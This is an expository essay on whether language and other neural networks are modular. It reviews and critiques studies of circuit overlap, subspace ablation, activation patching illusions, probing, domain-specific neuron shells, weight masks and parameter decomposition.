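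The two studies mostly agree about function. Altering the neurons for language barely affected other abilities, and formal circuits were nearly useless for functional tasks. The first experiment tests whether other abilities need the language neurons, while the second tests whether formal circuits are enough to perform functional tasks. Both separate language from other abilities more clearly than the overlap of edges does.

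### Circuits that serve several tasks

Other researchers have looked for components that different tasks share. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium, a small, early model. In one, the model identifies who received an object, and in the other it names an object's colour. The tasks differ in wording and topic, but both require picking one of several items mentioned in the text. The two circuits shared about 78 per cent of their attention heads and worked in largely the same way.

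The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes from results like this that models are built more from reusable subroutines than from isolated linguistic modules. An attention head that copies an item from earlier in the text, for example, could contribute to grammar, recall and reasoning. On this view, the parts a model uses for syntax may not be specific to syntax.

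However, shared components are weaker evidence for shared subroutines than they seem. Li and Subramani point out that earlier studies didn't check whether the shared components also appear in the circuits for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani did check, and found that component circuits overlapped heavily even between addition and science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs, and the other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which contains no information about the question. Components like these may be necessary for everything the model does, so their presence in two circuits isn't evidence that the tasks share a method.

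Models can also reuse individual neurons across tasks. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (Desai and Pendharkar, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism, made up of 28 MLP neurons, to answer several kinds of questions about cycles, such as weekdays and months. This reuse is much harder to attribute to general infrastructure, because the neurons are few and carry out a particular operation.

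Desai and Pendharkar then asked whether circuits with few neurons in common could still perform the same function. They gave Qwen2.5-7B questions about moving one or two steps forwards or backwards in seven cycles, including weekdays, months and musical notes. For each cycle, they searched one layer for a small set of MLP neurons that was enough to answer the questions. The median overlap between these sets was 0.12, which by itself would suggest that the model handles each cycle largely separately.

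They tested this by moving activations from one task to another. While the model answered a question about months, they set the weekday neurons to zero, which lowered its preference for the right month. They then replaced the zeros with the same neurons' activations from a weekday question. This restored much more of the lost preference when the weekday question asked for the same step, such as two forwards, than when it asked for a different one. The difference was 65% of the lost preference. The weekday neurons evidently carry something like "move two forwards", which the model can also use for months.

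This is evidence that the tasks share an operation even though their circuits overlap little, but nearly all of it comes from one model. It also shows that the low overlap understates how many neurons the tasks share. Desai and Pendharkar only counted cases in which zeroing the weekday neurons affected the answer about months, so in those cases the model was using neurons that its months circuit didn't include. Their search looked for the smallest sufficient set of neurons, and when several sets would do, it could pick a different one for each task.

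## Can two functions be separate when they share every neuron?

Desai and Pendharkar found a shared operation in circuits that had few neurons in common. The reverse is also possible: two functions can share every neuron and still be separate. An example is the earlier network that stored number and plausibility as a sum and a difference. Call the two values *a* and *b*, and divide by √2 so that the activations keep the same overall size:

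unit 1 = (a + b)/√2
unit 2 = (a − b)/√2

| Subject | a (number) | b (plausibility) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | +1 | +1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| key | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| cats | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| cat | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Later layers recover number as (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and plausibility as (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2. Setting unit 1 to zero erases both values for "keys" and "cat" and changes nothing for "key" and "cats". If the network guesses whenever a value is missing, accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent on both the verb and the adjective. Setting unit 2 to zero instead erases both values for "key" and "cats" and lowers accuracy by the same amount, so lesioning either unit alone does not distinguish the two functions.

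A lesion along a diagonal separates the two functions. Subtracting the average of the two units from each of them changes the activations for "keys" from 1.41 and 0 to 0.71 and −0.71. The value for number is then 0, while the value for plausibility is still 1. Replacing each unit with that average instead deletes plausibility and leaves number intact.

Neuroscientists say that units like these, which respond to combinations of variables, have *mixed selectivity*, and interpretability researchers call them polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that such units are common in both brains and artificial networks, that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that some representations may even span several layers. The two functions in the example are perfectly separable even though every unit is mixed, which contradicts the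 common view that a network with mixed selectivity has no modules.

### When no rotation is enough

The diagonals in this example are at right angles, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees (and flipping one of them) gives each function a coordinate of its own. Other arrangements need more than that. Suppose the network stores

unit 1 = a
unit 2 = a + b

and later layers read plausibility as unit 2 − unit 1. Removing unit 2 deletes plausibility and spares number. Removing unit 1 deletes number, but it also spoils plausibility, which now reads a + b. For "cats" that is 0 instead of −1.

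No rotation can fix this. A rotation gives two directions at right angles, and removing one leaves only the reading along the other. The remaining reading would have to be unit 1 to spare number and unit 2 − unit 1 to spare plausibility, but these two readings are not at right angles.

A more general map can separate number and plausibility. Let z₁ = unit 1 and z₂ = unit 2 − unit 1, so z₁ = a and z₂ = b. Setting z₁ to zero and converting back (unit 1 = z₁, unit 2 = z₁ + z₂) gives unit 1 = 0 and unit 2 = b, which removes number from both units and leaves plausibility unchanged.

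Such a map stretches some directions more than others. The ratio between the largest and smallest stretch is its *condition number*, which is 1 for a rotation and about 2.6 here. Separating two directions one degree apart would take a condition number of about 115. A map like that magnifies tiny differences in the network's activations, which is a reason to cap the condition number.

### From reordering to reshaping

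*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, by Saha, Bergen and Khosla, turns these cases into a general test. The researchers multiply a network's activations h by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (block for function A, block for function B, everything else)

They then allow Q increasing freedom:

- A *permutation* only reorders the units, so each function must have its own units.
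- An *orthogonal* map can rotate or reflect the space but keeps all lengths and angles.
- An *invertible* map can also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit on the condition number.

Every permutation is an orthogonal map, and every orthogonal map is invertible, so the strictest of these three families that separates two functions describes how the network arranges them. The functions in the first two-unit example are modular at the orthogonal level, while those in the second are modular only at the invertible level, which Saha and colleagues also call linear modularity.

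When three features share two units through superposition, no linear map, even an invertible one, can give each feature an independent direction, because the two units span only two dimensions.

The researchers learn Q in two ways. For small recurrent networks trained on explicit tasks, they fit a linear readout to each block and adjust Q until each block contains enough information to do its own task. A block can still contain information about the other task, so they also have to remove the blocks and see what fails.

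For vision and language models, they use a *contrastive* objective. Each sentence has one counterpart with the same meaning and another with the same structure. For "The keys on the cabinet are rusty", these could be "There are rusty keys on the cabinet" and "The cats on the sofa are sleepy". In the meaning block, the training loss for a sentence is

loss = −log [exp(similarity to its counterpart/τ) / sum of exp(similarity to each other sentence/τ)]

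where τ is a constant that controls how much the closest wrong sentences count. The loss falls as the paraphrase moves closer and other sentences move away. The structure block has the same loss with the other counterpart.

### The recurrent networks

To score a double dissociation, Saha and colleagues use an index:

index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

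with negative results set to zero. They applied it to ten networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue that says which to report. Intact, the networks were right 87.2 per cent of the time on both. Removing the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 50.8 per cent on motion and 83.6 on colour. Removing the colour subspace lowered it to 84.6 on motion and 55.8 on colour. The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

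That result is strong, because guessing is right half the time and the index could hardly exceed 0.37 on this task. Only invertible maps achieved it. With permutations and rotations, the index stayed near zero at every subspace size the researchers tried, as it did in the network that stored a and a + b. Removing the leftover block lowered both scores to about 72 per cent, so the two functions also depend on something they share.

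In the main experiment, each network had 256 units and was trained on 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues compared pointing away from a stimulus with pointing towards the stronger of two stimuli, two tasks that should have little in common. They removed each subspace at every time step. Some networks used the activation function softplus, which pushes negative inputs towards zero, and others used tanh, which squeezes every input to between −1 and 1.

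| | Single units | Orthogonal map | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the single-unit column, units are assigned to tasks by how much their activity varies on each task. This classed 74 per cent of softplus units as specialised, compared with 30 per cent of tanh units. Searching for a better assignment of the tanh units raised their index only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lack modules, which seems right at the level of units but is wrong at the level of subspaces.

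An answer counted as correct if it was within a tenth of a circle on either side of the target, so random pointing would be correct a fifth of the time. If lesions reduce a network to random pointing, the index can't go much above 0.8. The index is close to that limit for the softplus networks and a little over halfway to it for the tanh networks.

The figures also show that the search for Q is imperfect. Invertible maps include all rotations, so the best invertible map can't be worse than the best rotation, yet the softplus index fell from 0.73 with rotations to 0.70 with invertible maps. A low index, including the 0.08 for tanh units, may therefore mean that the search missed a separation.

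### Pictures and sentences

For vision, Saha and colleagues redrew photographs in the styles of paintings. The test set combined 100 scenes with 100 styles, so each picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. They looked up each picture's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace of the image model Swin-Base, and compared how often the neighbours shared its content and how often they shared its style.

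| | Same-style neighbours, style subspace relative to content subspace | Same-content neighbours, content subspace relative to style subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 times | 1.0 times |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 times | 2.6 times |
| Invertible | 16.1 times | 5.3 times |

Most other image models showed a similar pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family, where none of the maps isolated style well. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the content subspace grouped the pictures by shape and the style subspace grouped them by texture, as expected.

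For language, the researchers learned Q from 3,900 pairs of paraphrases and tested it on 627 new sentences. Another language model wrote 70 paraphrases of each sentence and 70 sentences with the same structure but different words. To pass the test for structure, the nearest neighbour had to be the one sentence with the same structure rather than any of 70 paraphrases. To pass the test for meaning, it had to be the one paraphrase rather than any of 70 sentences with the same structure. The score measures the advantage of the right subspace over the wrong one. If the right subspace succeeds for 80 per cent of sentences and the wrong one for 5 per cent, the score is (80 − 5)/80, or 0.94.

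| Model | Permutation: structure / meaning | Orthogonal: structure / meaning | Invertible: structure / meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

The paper attributes its main language results to GPT-2 XL in the running text but to Pythia 410M in the caption. The caption is right, because the numbers match those in the appendix for Pythia 410M. The mistake makes little difference, since the rotations and invertible maps clearly beat the permutations in all three models.

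More seriously, the abstract says that syntax and semantics "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the experiments on language and vision models include no ablation. Nobody removed the syntax subspace from a language model and checked whether it still wrote "are". The appendix adds more models, layers and controls, but its ablations are all on recurrent networks. The discussion calls behavioural tests of the larger models a "natural next step".

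Saha and colleagues have shown that one can sort sentences by structure in one subspace of a language model's activations and by meaning in another. They haven't shown that the model uses either subspace. They also averaged the activations over all the words of a sentence, whereas the model has to choose "are" at one word, "cabinet". The subspace that sorts whole sentences may not be the one that encodes grammatical number at that word.

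The structure subspace may not even capture structure. The paper's examples of sentences with the same structure include "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" and "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting". All ten examples contain "through", "their" and "when". The researchers report that such sentences seldom have the same word in the same position, but position matters less once the activations are averaged. The structure subspace might be matching small grammatical words, and the meaning subspace might be matching the nouns and verbs that paraphrases share.

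Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used sentences that make this explanation less likely. Their pairs with matching structure include "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", which have no words in common. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. To estimate a sentence's syntax direction, they averaged the activations of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. To estimate its meaning direction, they averaged translations into six languages. They then removed one direction at a time:

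new activation = x − [(x · s)/(s · s)] s

where x is the sentence's activation and s is the direction to remove.

Removing the syntax direction made sentences with matching structure much less similar, and removing the meaning direction did the same to paraphrases. Removing the meaning direction hardly affected sentences with matching structure, but removing the syntax direction also made paraphrases less similar. The separation is partial and asymmetric, which would make sense if a representation of meaning has to include who did what to whom.

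Removing a direction is closer to a lesion than nearest-neighbour search is, but Acevedo and colleagues also measured the similarity of representations rather than the model's output. They calculated the direction separately for each sentence, so the experiment doesn't identify one fixed subspace for syntax. A direct test would remove a fixed subspace at "cabinet" and record the probabilities of "are" and "is", then do the same for "rusty" and "sleepy" at the next word.

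### Could the map create the separation?

A flexible enough nonlinear map can make any algorithm fit a network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check whether a flexible linear map could similarly produce misleading results. For pairs of recurrent-network tasks that share most of their computation, the index never exceeded 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In the motion and colour networks, the index averaged 0.26 for the learned maps, 0.0009 for random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts, and 0.01 for maps learned from shuffled answers.

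The image model's subspaces also lost their selectivity when the researchers shuffled the labels for content and style. In another control, they tried to separate the content of handwritten digit images from the digit category. This should be impossible, since anything that identifies the exact content also identifies the digit, and the method did fail.

These controls show that the method doesn't find a double dissociation wherever someone looks for one. They are convincing for the recurrent networks, where the researchers also removed the subspaces, but less helpful for language. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that could carry over to new examples, so the map's failure on them mainly shows that its success with the real labels didn't come from memorising.

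The controls also don't include an untrained network. If a map could sort sentences by structure and meaning using the activations of a model with random weights, the separation would come from the words in the input, not from anything the model had learned. Some of the maps for images had condition numbers around 10,000, so they may have magnified differences too small to matter to the network.

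### Waking a dormant pathway

Ablation has a problem of its own, because removing a subspace can change behaviour even when the network doesn't use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the underlying problem with a tiny network. It copies an input x through three units:

units = (x, 0, x)
output = 2 × unit 2 + unit 3

Unit 3 carries the signal. Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is *dormant*, meaning that it would affect the output if it were active, but it is always zero.

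An input of 1 gives units of (1, 0, 1). Suppose we patch in the activation for an input of 5 along the diagonal between units 1 and 2. The average of those two units has to rise from 0.5 to 2.5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have found where the network stores its input, although unit 3 is still 1.

Removing the same diagonal is just as misleading. Subtracting the average of 0.5 from units 1 and 2 gives (0.5, −0.5, 1), so the output is 2 × (−0.5) + 1 = 0. The signal seems to be gone, so a researcher would conclude that the network needs this subspace.

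Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on a task that required the model to work out who received an object. Patching one learned direction in an MLP removed 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, while patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened that preference. After they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test, falling from 140.7 to 127.5 per cent, so learned directions aren't always illusory.

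The training objective can also exaggerate an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of patching an activation's orthogonal parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. If patching the whole moves the output by 1, patching one part can move it by 1.2 only if patching the rest moves it by about −0.2. A larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the part isolates a concept more cleanly.

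A test on 14 models used distributed alignment search, which learns directions for patching. At the last step before the output, directions trained to make the new answer as probable as possible moved the output more than changing the entire input did, with medians for each model ranging from 1.6 to 3.0 times as much. When the training objective aimed for the true effect, the typical error was 3 per cent. On sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, the learned direction overshot in all 84 cases. A simple safeguard is to patch the whole activation at the same place and report both effects.

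All of these tests swap activations between inputs, so the figures don't apply to ablation. The problem is also less likely to affect the recurrent-network experiments, because Saha and colleagues trained Q to support readouts rather than to maximise the damage from a lesion. They kept the version of each map that produced the largest selective losses during training, but they calculated the index on new trials.

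It is less clear how often real models have dormant pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted dormant pathways in four language models and tested the models on pronouns and on agreement in phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". The pathways were inactive on every normal test sentence. When they trained directions on the pronoun task in models with the more easily visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100 per cent of successful patches worked mainly through those pathways.

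In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful patches depended on neurons being active outside their normal range. The share was about 30 per cent for agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, when the patches used directions that the researchers had deliberately kept away from the main signal. The low figures are reassuring, but Liu and Chen couldn't reliably detect pathways in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

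Concluding that an intervention spared a function requires as much caution as concluding that it impaired one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), by Grant and colleagues, describes interventions that appear harmless in some contexts and change behaviour in others. A model that still prefers "rusty" after losing its syntax subspace might fail on a different sentence, so researchers would have to test it on many kinds of sentence before concluding that its handling of meaning was intact.

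### How sparse autoencoders differ

Sparse autoencoders also look for structure that single units hide, but they start without a function in mind. An autoencoder turns each activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from the few that are active. Its training loss is roughly

loss = reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

where λ sets how strongly training favours inactive features. The list can be longer than the number of units, so an autoencoder could in principle recover all three features that share two units, which no invertible map can do.

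The result might include separate features for plural nouns, metal objects and furniture. This division is finer than the one Saha and colleagues were looking for, and it doesn't settle whether syntax and meaning are separate. Fifty features for grammar and fifty for meaning could all be necessary for both the verb and the adjective. To test whether syntax and meaning are separate, a researcher would have to group the features by function, remove each group and look for a double dissociation.

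Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of method. In the first, researchers divide a network into parts and then work out what each part does. In the second, they start with a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. Sparse autoencoders usually belong to the first kind, and the search for a syntax subspace belongs to the second. An autoencoder can reveal a function nobody had thought of, whereas Saha and colleagues can test only the two functions they chose.

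### Is a subspace a part or a process?

A subspace can count as anatomy if its directions function as real parts of the network, which depends on where the subspace is. The residual stream's axes are largely arbitrary, so a direction that combines several units is about as good a candidate for a part as a single unit. Inside an MLP, single units are better candidates.

Makelov and colleagues point out that even their illusion depends on this choice. In their three-unit network, rotating the axes can make the misleading diagonal the direction that carries the signal. They call it an illusion in real models because they treat the boundaries of attention heads and MLPs as genuine, since these components tend to do different kinds of work. If one could mix activations freely across components, there would be much less reason to call the direction illusory.

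A subspace also lacks much of what makes anatomical modularity useful in a brain. Saha and colleagues note that when a function has its own neurons, other circuits need to connect only to those, and local damage can spare everything else. A researcher with the right matrix can remove a direction that spans shared neurons in an artificial network, whereas a stroke can't do this in a brain. Subspace modularity therefore matters mostly to someone who wants to change one function and leave another alone.

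The argument also risks circularity, because a learned subspace is defined only by the function researchers selected it for. The claim still has content if researchers fix the subspace in advance, it works on new examples, and it could have failed to exist, as it did for tasks that share their computation. I'd call such a subspace anatomical only in a weak sense.

The lesions to recurrent networks are also evidence for processing modularity, since they disrupted one task and largely spared the other while the network was running. They support the weaker form of the claim, that two processes can fail separately, but they don't show the stronger form, encapsulation. A network could keep number and plausibility in completely separate subspaces at one layer and combine them at the next, so that a hint about jangling keys changes the verb. The nearest-neighbour results for language models support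 neither form, because they show how the models arrange information about sentences, not what any process does with it.

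## Does information that can be decoded have weights of its own?

Sorting sentences by their nearest neighbours is one way to show that a network's activations contain some information. The more common way is to use a *probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read one property out of the activations. To test for the subject's number at "cabinet", the researcher records the activations there for thousands of sentences, labels each sentence singular or plural, and fits

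score = w · activations + b

so that the score is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the number of the subject is present at "cabinet" in a form that a weighted sum can read. This leaves open whether the network uses that information, and whether any separate part of the network computed it.

The probe may even supply the decoded information itself. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical category may really be detecting which word is present. If the activations identify the word "keys", a flexible probe can memorise that "keys" is a plural noun.

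*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard safeguard, the *control task*. It gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so "keys" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a probe with a hidden layer named the right part of speech for 97.3 per cent of words, but it also got 92.8 per cent of the random labels right. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels and only 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its success is better evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of neurons.

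*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises control tasks on the grounds that a high score on random labels may not be due to the probe, because the activations may already make each word easy to identify. Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to test for other shortcuts. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed successive steps of a model's reasoning. One of its controls gave every state at the same step the same random label, to measure how well a probe could score by recognising the step.

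Control tasks don't show that a network uses the information a probe finds. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with activation patching in vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could decode the count from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count.

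### Neurons for subjects and neurons for languages

Even information that a network uses may have no neurons of its own. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, looked for such neurons in three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and a total of 939,008 MLP neurons. They compared two sets of four domains. One set was school and university subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science). The other was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

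For each neuron, they averaged the size of its activation over the text of each domain and calculated

share of a domain = average on that domain / sum of the averages on all four domains

The neuron's *max-share* is the largest of its four shares. It is 0.25 for a neuron with no preference and 1 for a neuron that is active in only one domain. A neuron that averages 3.0 on Chinese and 0.5 on each of the other three domains has a max-share of 3.0/4.5, or 0.67. Armstrong and colleagues set the threshold for a strong preference at 0.60, which requires a neuron to be 4.5 times as active in one domain as its average in the other three.

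They then took the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest share for each domain, which they call its *shell*, and set them to zero. They first excluded the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest average activations, which removes the most obvious outliers. To separate the effect of a shell from the effect of losing any 2 per cent of neurons, they also removed an equal number of random neurons:

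damage = loss without the shell − loss without the random neurons

If the loss on Chinese text is 9.0 with the Chinese shell removed and 2.5 with random neurons removed, the damage is 6.5 (these figures are invented). The *damage matrix* has a row for each of the four shells and a column for each of the four domains tested. If every domain has its own neurons, the numbers on the diagonal will be large and the rest will be close to zero. For subjects, the matrix shows the drop in accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead of the difference in loss.

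| | Subjects | Languages and code |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons above the threshold | None | 0.65–1.14% |
| Average damage to the shell's own domain | 0.121–0.181 (accuracy) | 1.82–3.37 (loss) |
| Average damage to other domains | 0.031–0.076 (accuracy) | −0.060 to 0.006 (loss) |
| Greatest overlap between two shells | 0.016 | 0.003 |

Languages showed a clean double dissociation. Damage of 3.37 means that the right next token was about a thirtieth as probable as after the random lesion, while the other domains were almost unaffected. By contrast, no neuron passed the threshold for a subject, although a linear probe could identify a question's subject with more than 85 per cent accuracy. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about the subject is present in the activations but has no dedicated neurons.

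The contrast between subjects and languages is real, but the paper overstates it. It calls the damage matrices for subjects flat, yet removing a subject's shell lowered accuracy by apparently 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and by 3 to 8 points on others. It also says damage on the diagonal was at most 2.4 times the damage elsewhere. That can't be right, because the model with the lowest average damage elsewhere, 0.031, must have a ratio of at least 0.121/0.031, or 3.9. Subjects therefore look partly separable. How much they differ from languages is hard to judge, because damage to subjects was measured by accuracy, which can only fall as far as guessing, and damage to languages by loss, which has no upper limit.

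The lack of overlap between language shells is weak evidence too. Two random sets of 2 per cent would overlap by about 0.010, and nearly all the subject shells overlap by less than that. The low overlap is partly a result of the measure itself, because a neuron's four shares add up to 1, so a high share for one domain leaves less for the others.

The threshold may be too strict to settle the matter. The four language shells together contain about 8 per cent of a model's neurons, and at most 1.14 per cent of neurons pass the threshold, so at least six in seven neurons in these shells fail it. The probe result is also less surprising than it seems, because a question that contains "mitosis" is easy to recognise as biology from that word alone, and Armstrong and colleagues report no control task.

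### Does the training data explain the difference?

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the training data overlap in their tokens. Chinese and English text consist mostly of different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts one group of neurons and mostly leaves those for English unchanged. Questions about biology and physics share their grammar and much of their vocabulary, so training on either adjusts many of the same neurons. Shells therefore form "where and only where training data was modular at the token level".

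Separate tokens plausibly encourage separate neurons, but the experiments don't test this because nobody varied the training data. The model also has to write different characters in Chinese than in English. The shells for Spanish and Chinese are concentrated in the last layers, so they may mainly contain neurons that help produce Spanish words and Chinese characters, rather than everything the model needs to process those languages.

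The results for mathematics fit the account less well. The researchers gave the models 150 school mathematics problems written in English. Removing the code shell lowered accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. Removing the English shell lowered it by 13 points in one model and made little difference in the other two. Accuracy therefore depended more on the code shell than on the shell for the language of the problems. Removing the Chinese shell lowered accuracy by 10 points in the Llama model but only 1.3 in the Qwen model, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to how much Chinese mathematics was presumably in each model's training data. But Qwen comes from Alibaba, a Chinese company, so its training data probably contained the most.

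The neuron study by Han and colleagues conflicts with the claim that shells form *only* where tokens differ. They could alter the neurons for grammar with almost no effect on physical reasoning, although both sets of tasks were in English. They chose neurons by their effect on the answer rather than by how active they were, so they may have found specialised neurons that max-share misses. If shells formed only where tokens differ, a model should have no separate neurons for syntax and meaning, because a sentence like "The keys on the cabinet are rusty" involves both.

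A direct test would be to train two small models on the same English text. In one, every word in a biology passage would have a token used only in biology passages, so "cell" would be a different token there than in a prison novel. If the account is right, only this model should develop a shell for biology.

### Masking weights

Subjects could also share neurons and still depend on different weights. In 2020, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that units can be mere "wires" that carry signals, while the weights do the computing. To find the weights that a task needs, they trained a *mask*:

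1. Train a network on several tasks, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 0.9.
3. Switch weights on or off at random according to these probabilities, and run the network on one task only.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce errors on that task, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

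The mask either keeps each weight unchanged or removes it, because rescaling weights might make the network do something new.

One experiment used a network that received four numbers and had to add the first pair and the second pair, keeping the last two digits of each sum. The addition is the same both times, so an efficient network would learn it once and reuse it. These are the results for a simple feedforward network:

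| Weights in the network | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for the first sum | 20% | 94% |
| All except those for the second sum | 92% | 21% |

The last two rows show a double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. The network has separate weights for the two sums, but a theory of arithmetic doesn't need separate principles for them. A language model could likewise have separate weights for applying the agreement rule in "The keys are" and in "Are the keys", so finding two parts doesn't mean there are two kinds of knowledge.

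In a second experiment, a network had to either add or multiply the same two numbers. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. Csordás and colleagues conclude that networks specialise but tend not to reuse what they have learned. The suggested reason is that reusing one adder would require the network to bring both pairs of numbers in the first experiment into the same form, which is hard to learn. They also conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks have the same inputs and outputs than on whether the tasks are similar. This supports a version of Armstrong and colleagues' account, since texts in different languages have different inputs and outputs.

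They also trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into "JUMP JUMP". The networks had learned all the combinations, but the mask was trained on examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other verbs appeared with words like "twice". If the networks had one general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it, and "jump twice" should still have worked. Performance on such commands dropped sharply, which suggests that the networks had learned some weights for particular combinations. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a mask removes everything its training examples don't need, which might include the weights that let a general rule apply to "jump".

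### Splitting the weights into components

A mask has to keep or remove each weight as a whole, so it can't separate two functions that use the same weight. Take the earlier network that stores number (*a*) and plausibility (*b*) as a + b in one unit and a − b in the other, and suppose the next weight matrix simply doubles both units. This matrix is the sum of two simpler ones, written here row by row:

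[2, 0; 0, 2] = [1, 1; 1, 1] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

The first matrix on the right produces (2a, 2a), which carries only number, and the second produces (2b, −2b), which carries only plausibility. Removing either of the original weights of 2 damages both functions, while removing either matrix on the right deletes one function and leaves the other intact.

*Parameter decomposition* looks for such matrices. Each is *rank-one*, meaning it reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along one direction. But any weight matrix can be split up in endless ways. The matrix above also equals [2, 0; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 0, 2], with one component for each unit. Researchers therefore prefer the decomposition in which the network needs the fewest components on any one input. To choose the verb, it needs only one component in the first decomposition but both in the second.

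*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) presented the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Its components were each as large as the whole network, and researchers had to guess in advance how many components an input would need. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) switched to rank-one components and trained small networks to predict each component's importance for a given input on a scale from 0 to 1. If a component's importance is 0.3, reducing it to anywhere between 30 and 100 per cent of its strength should leave the output unchanged. The method tests random combinations of such reductions. It recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks.

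Random reductions can miss important components. Suppose one component adds 3 to the preference for "are" and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does, so both matter. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the combination of reductions that does the most harm, and train the components to withstand it. They applied this to all the attention and MLP weight matrices of a four-layer language model. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. They left out the rest, which convert tokens into activations and back. This produced about 10,000 active components, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token.

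One component responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the model's output only when "it" or "there" comes earlier, as in "there is". In "The keys on the cabinet are", it would probably respond to "are" without affecting the output. Like most attention-layer components, it is spread over more than one attention head.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.59. A search for the fewest components that could produce "her" found six, which alone gave it a probability of 0.90. But keeping these six and reducing the others in the most harmful way lowered the probability to below 0.0005. A search that guarded against such reductions kept 150 components. The six are enough to produce "her", but the model's actual computation also involves many components that favour or suppress other words. Bushnaq and colleagues expect most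 searches for subnetworks to have this weakness, including those that use learned masks. A small set of weights for "are" might therefore be only the most visible part of what the model uses.

### How far the method reaches

Even this decomposition is imperfect. When the supposedly unimportant components are randomly reduced, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 27 per cent of its training. A longer search for harmful reductions still finds combinations of these components that wreck the output. The model is also tiny by current standards, with 67 million parameters.

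Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the method on single weight matrices from larger models. They gave a language model judge four texts on which one component was active and a fifth taken from another component's texts, on which the first might also be active. The judge had to find the odd one out, and guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. For a matrix from Qwen-3-8B, the judge was right 22 per cent of the time with components from the older method and 57 per cent with components from theirs.

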